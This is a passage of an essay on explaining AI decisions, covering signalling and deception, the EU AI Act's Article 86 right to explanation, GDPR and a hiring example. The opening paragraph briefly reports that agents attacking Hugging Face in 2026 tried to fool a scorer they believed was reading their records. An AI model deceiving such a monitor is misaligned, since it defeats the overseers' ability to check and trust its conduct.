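Suppose drivers who are about to turn slow down 90% of the time and other drivers 10% of the time. Slowing down then favours a turn by 9 to 1. If the other drivers learn to slow down just as often to mislead observers, the ratio falls to 1 to 1, and slowing down is no longer evidence of a turn. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 similarly tried to fool a scorer they believed was reading their records. An observer can look for actions that a pretender would be reluctant to take. For example,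 a driver who wants to stay on the main road can easily slow down for a moment, but won't leave it.

### What the law requires

Explanations can also be a legal duty. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The official text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, sets three main conditions:

- An organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The Act calls this organisation the deployer.
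- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person believes that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, so the delivery robot probably falls outside it. Article 86 also excludes one category in the annex, so the right does not apply to safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*. A driver could not use the right to find out why an automated traffic system had closed a lane.

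The date the right takes effect is not entirely clear. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It left Article 86 unchanged but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, obligations that the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

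People already have the right on paper, but the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The Act will apply to high-risk systems in use before then only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A court may have to decide whether someone who asks for an explanation today is entitled to one.

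The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, opinion now favours such a right. The article cites the opinion of an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, that people should learn both the method of calculation and the reasons for the result. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

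### Would an intention be a good enough answer?

Article 86 does not mention intentions, code or causes, so it leaves the form of the explanation open. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which is a useful test for an intention-based explanation.

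Suppose the nurse applies for a post in intensive care, and the hospital rejects her after a program ranks the applicants. The explanation "The program was trying to find the most suitable people" would be true for every applicant, so it gives her nothing to challenge. It also leaves out the program's role in the decision, such as whether a manager looked at her application or simply accepted the ranking.

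A better answer would be that the program scored her 54 out of 100, mainly because it found no intensive care experience in her application, and that the manager read only applications that scored above 60. If she has worked in intensive care for two years, she can now point out the mistake. This answer gives the hospital's procedure and the program's belief about her, and the program's goal adds almost nothing to it, as with Zerilli's parole network.

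The answer also has to be true of her case. A policy graph could show that the program usually rejects people without such experience, but she may have been an exception. If courts follow the Advocate General's reading of the GDPR, the hospital would also have to explain how the program calculated her score. Neither a goal nor a graph of past decisions would show that.

The goal matters more when the system has several and must choose between them. Suppose the hospital has told a language-model agent to find the best applicant and to fill the post quickly. If the agent rejected the nurse because she could not start until March, one of the main things the hospital should explain is that the agent put speed first. She could accept every fact in the explanation and still object to that priority.
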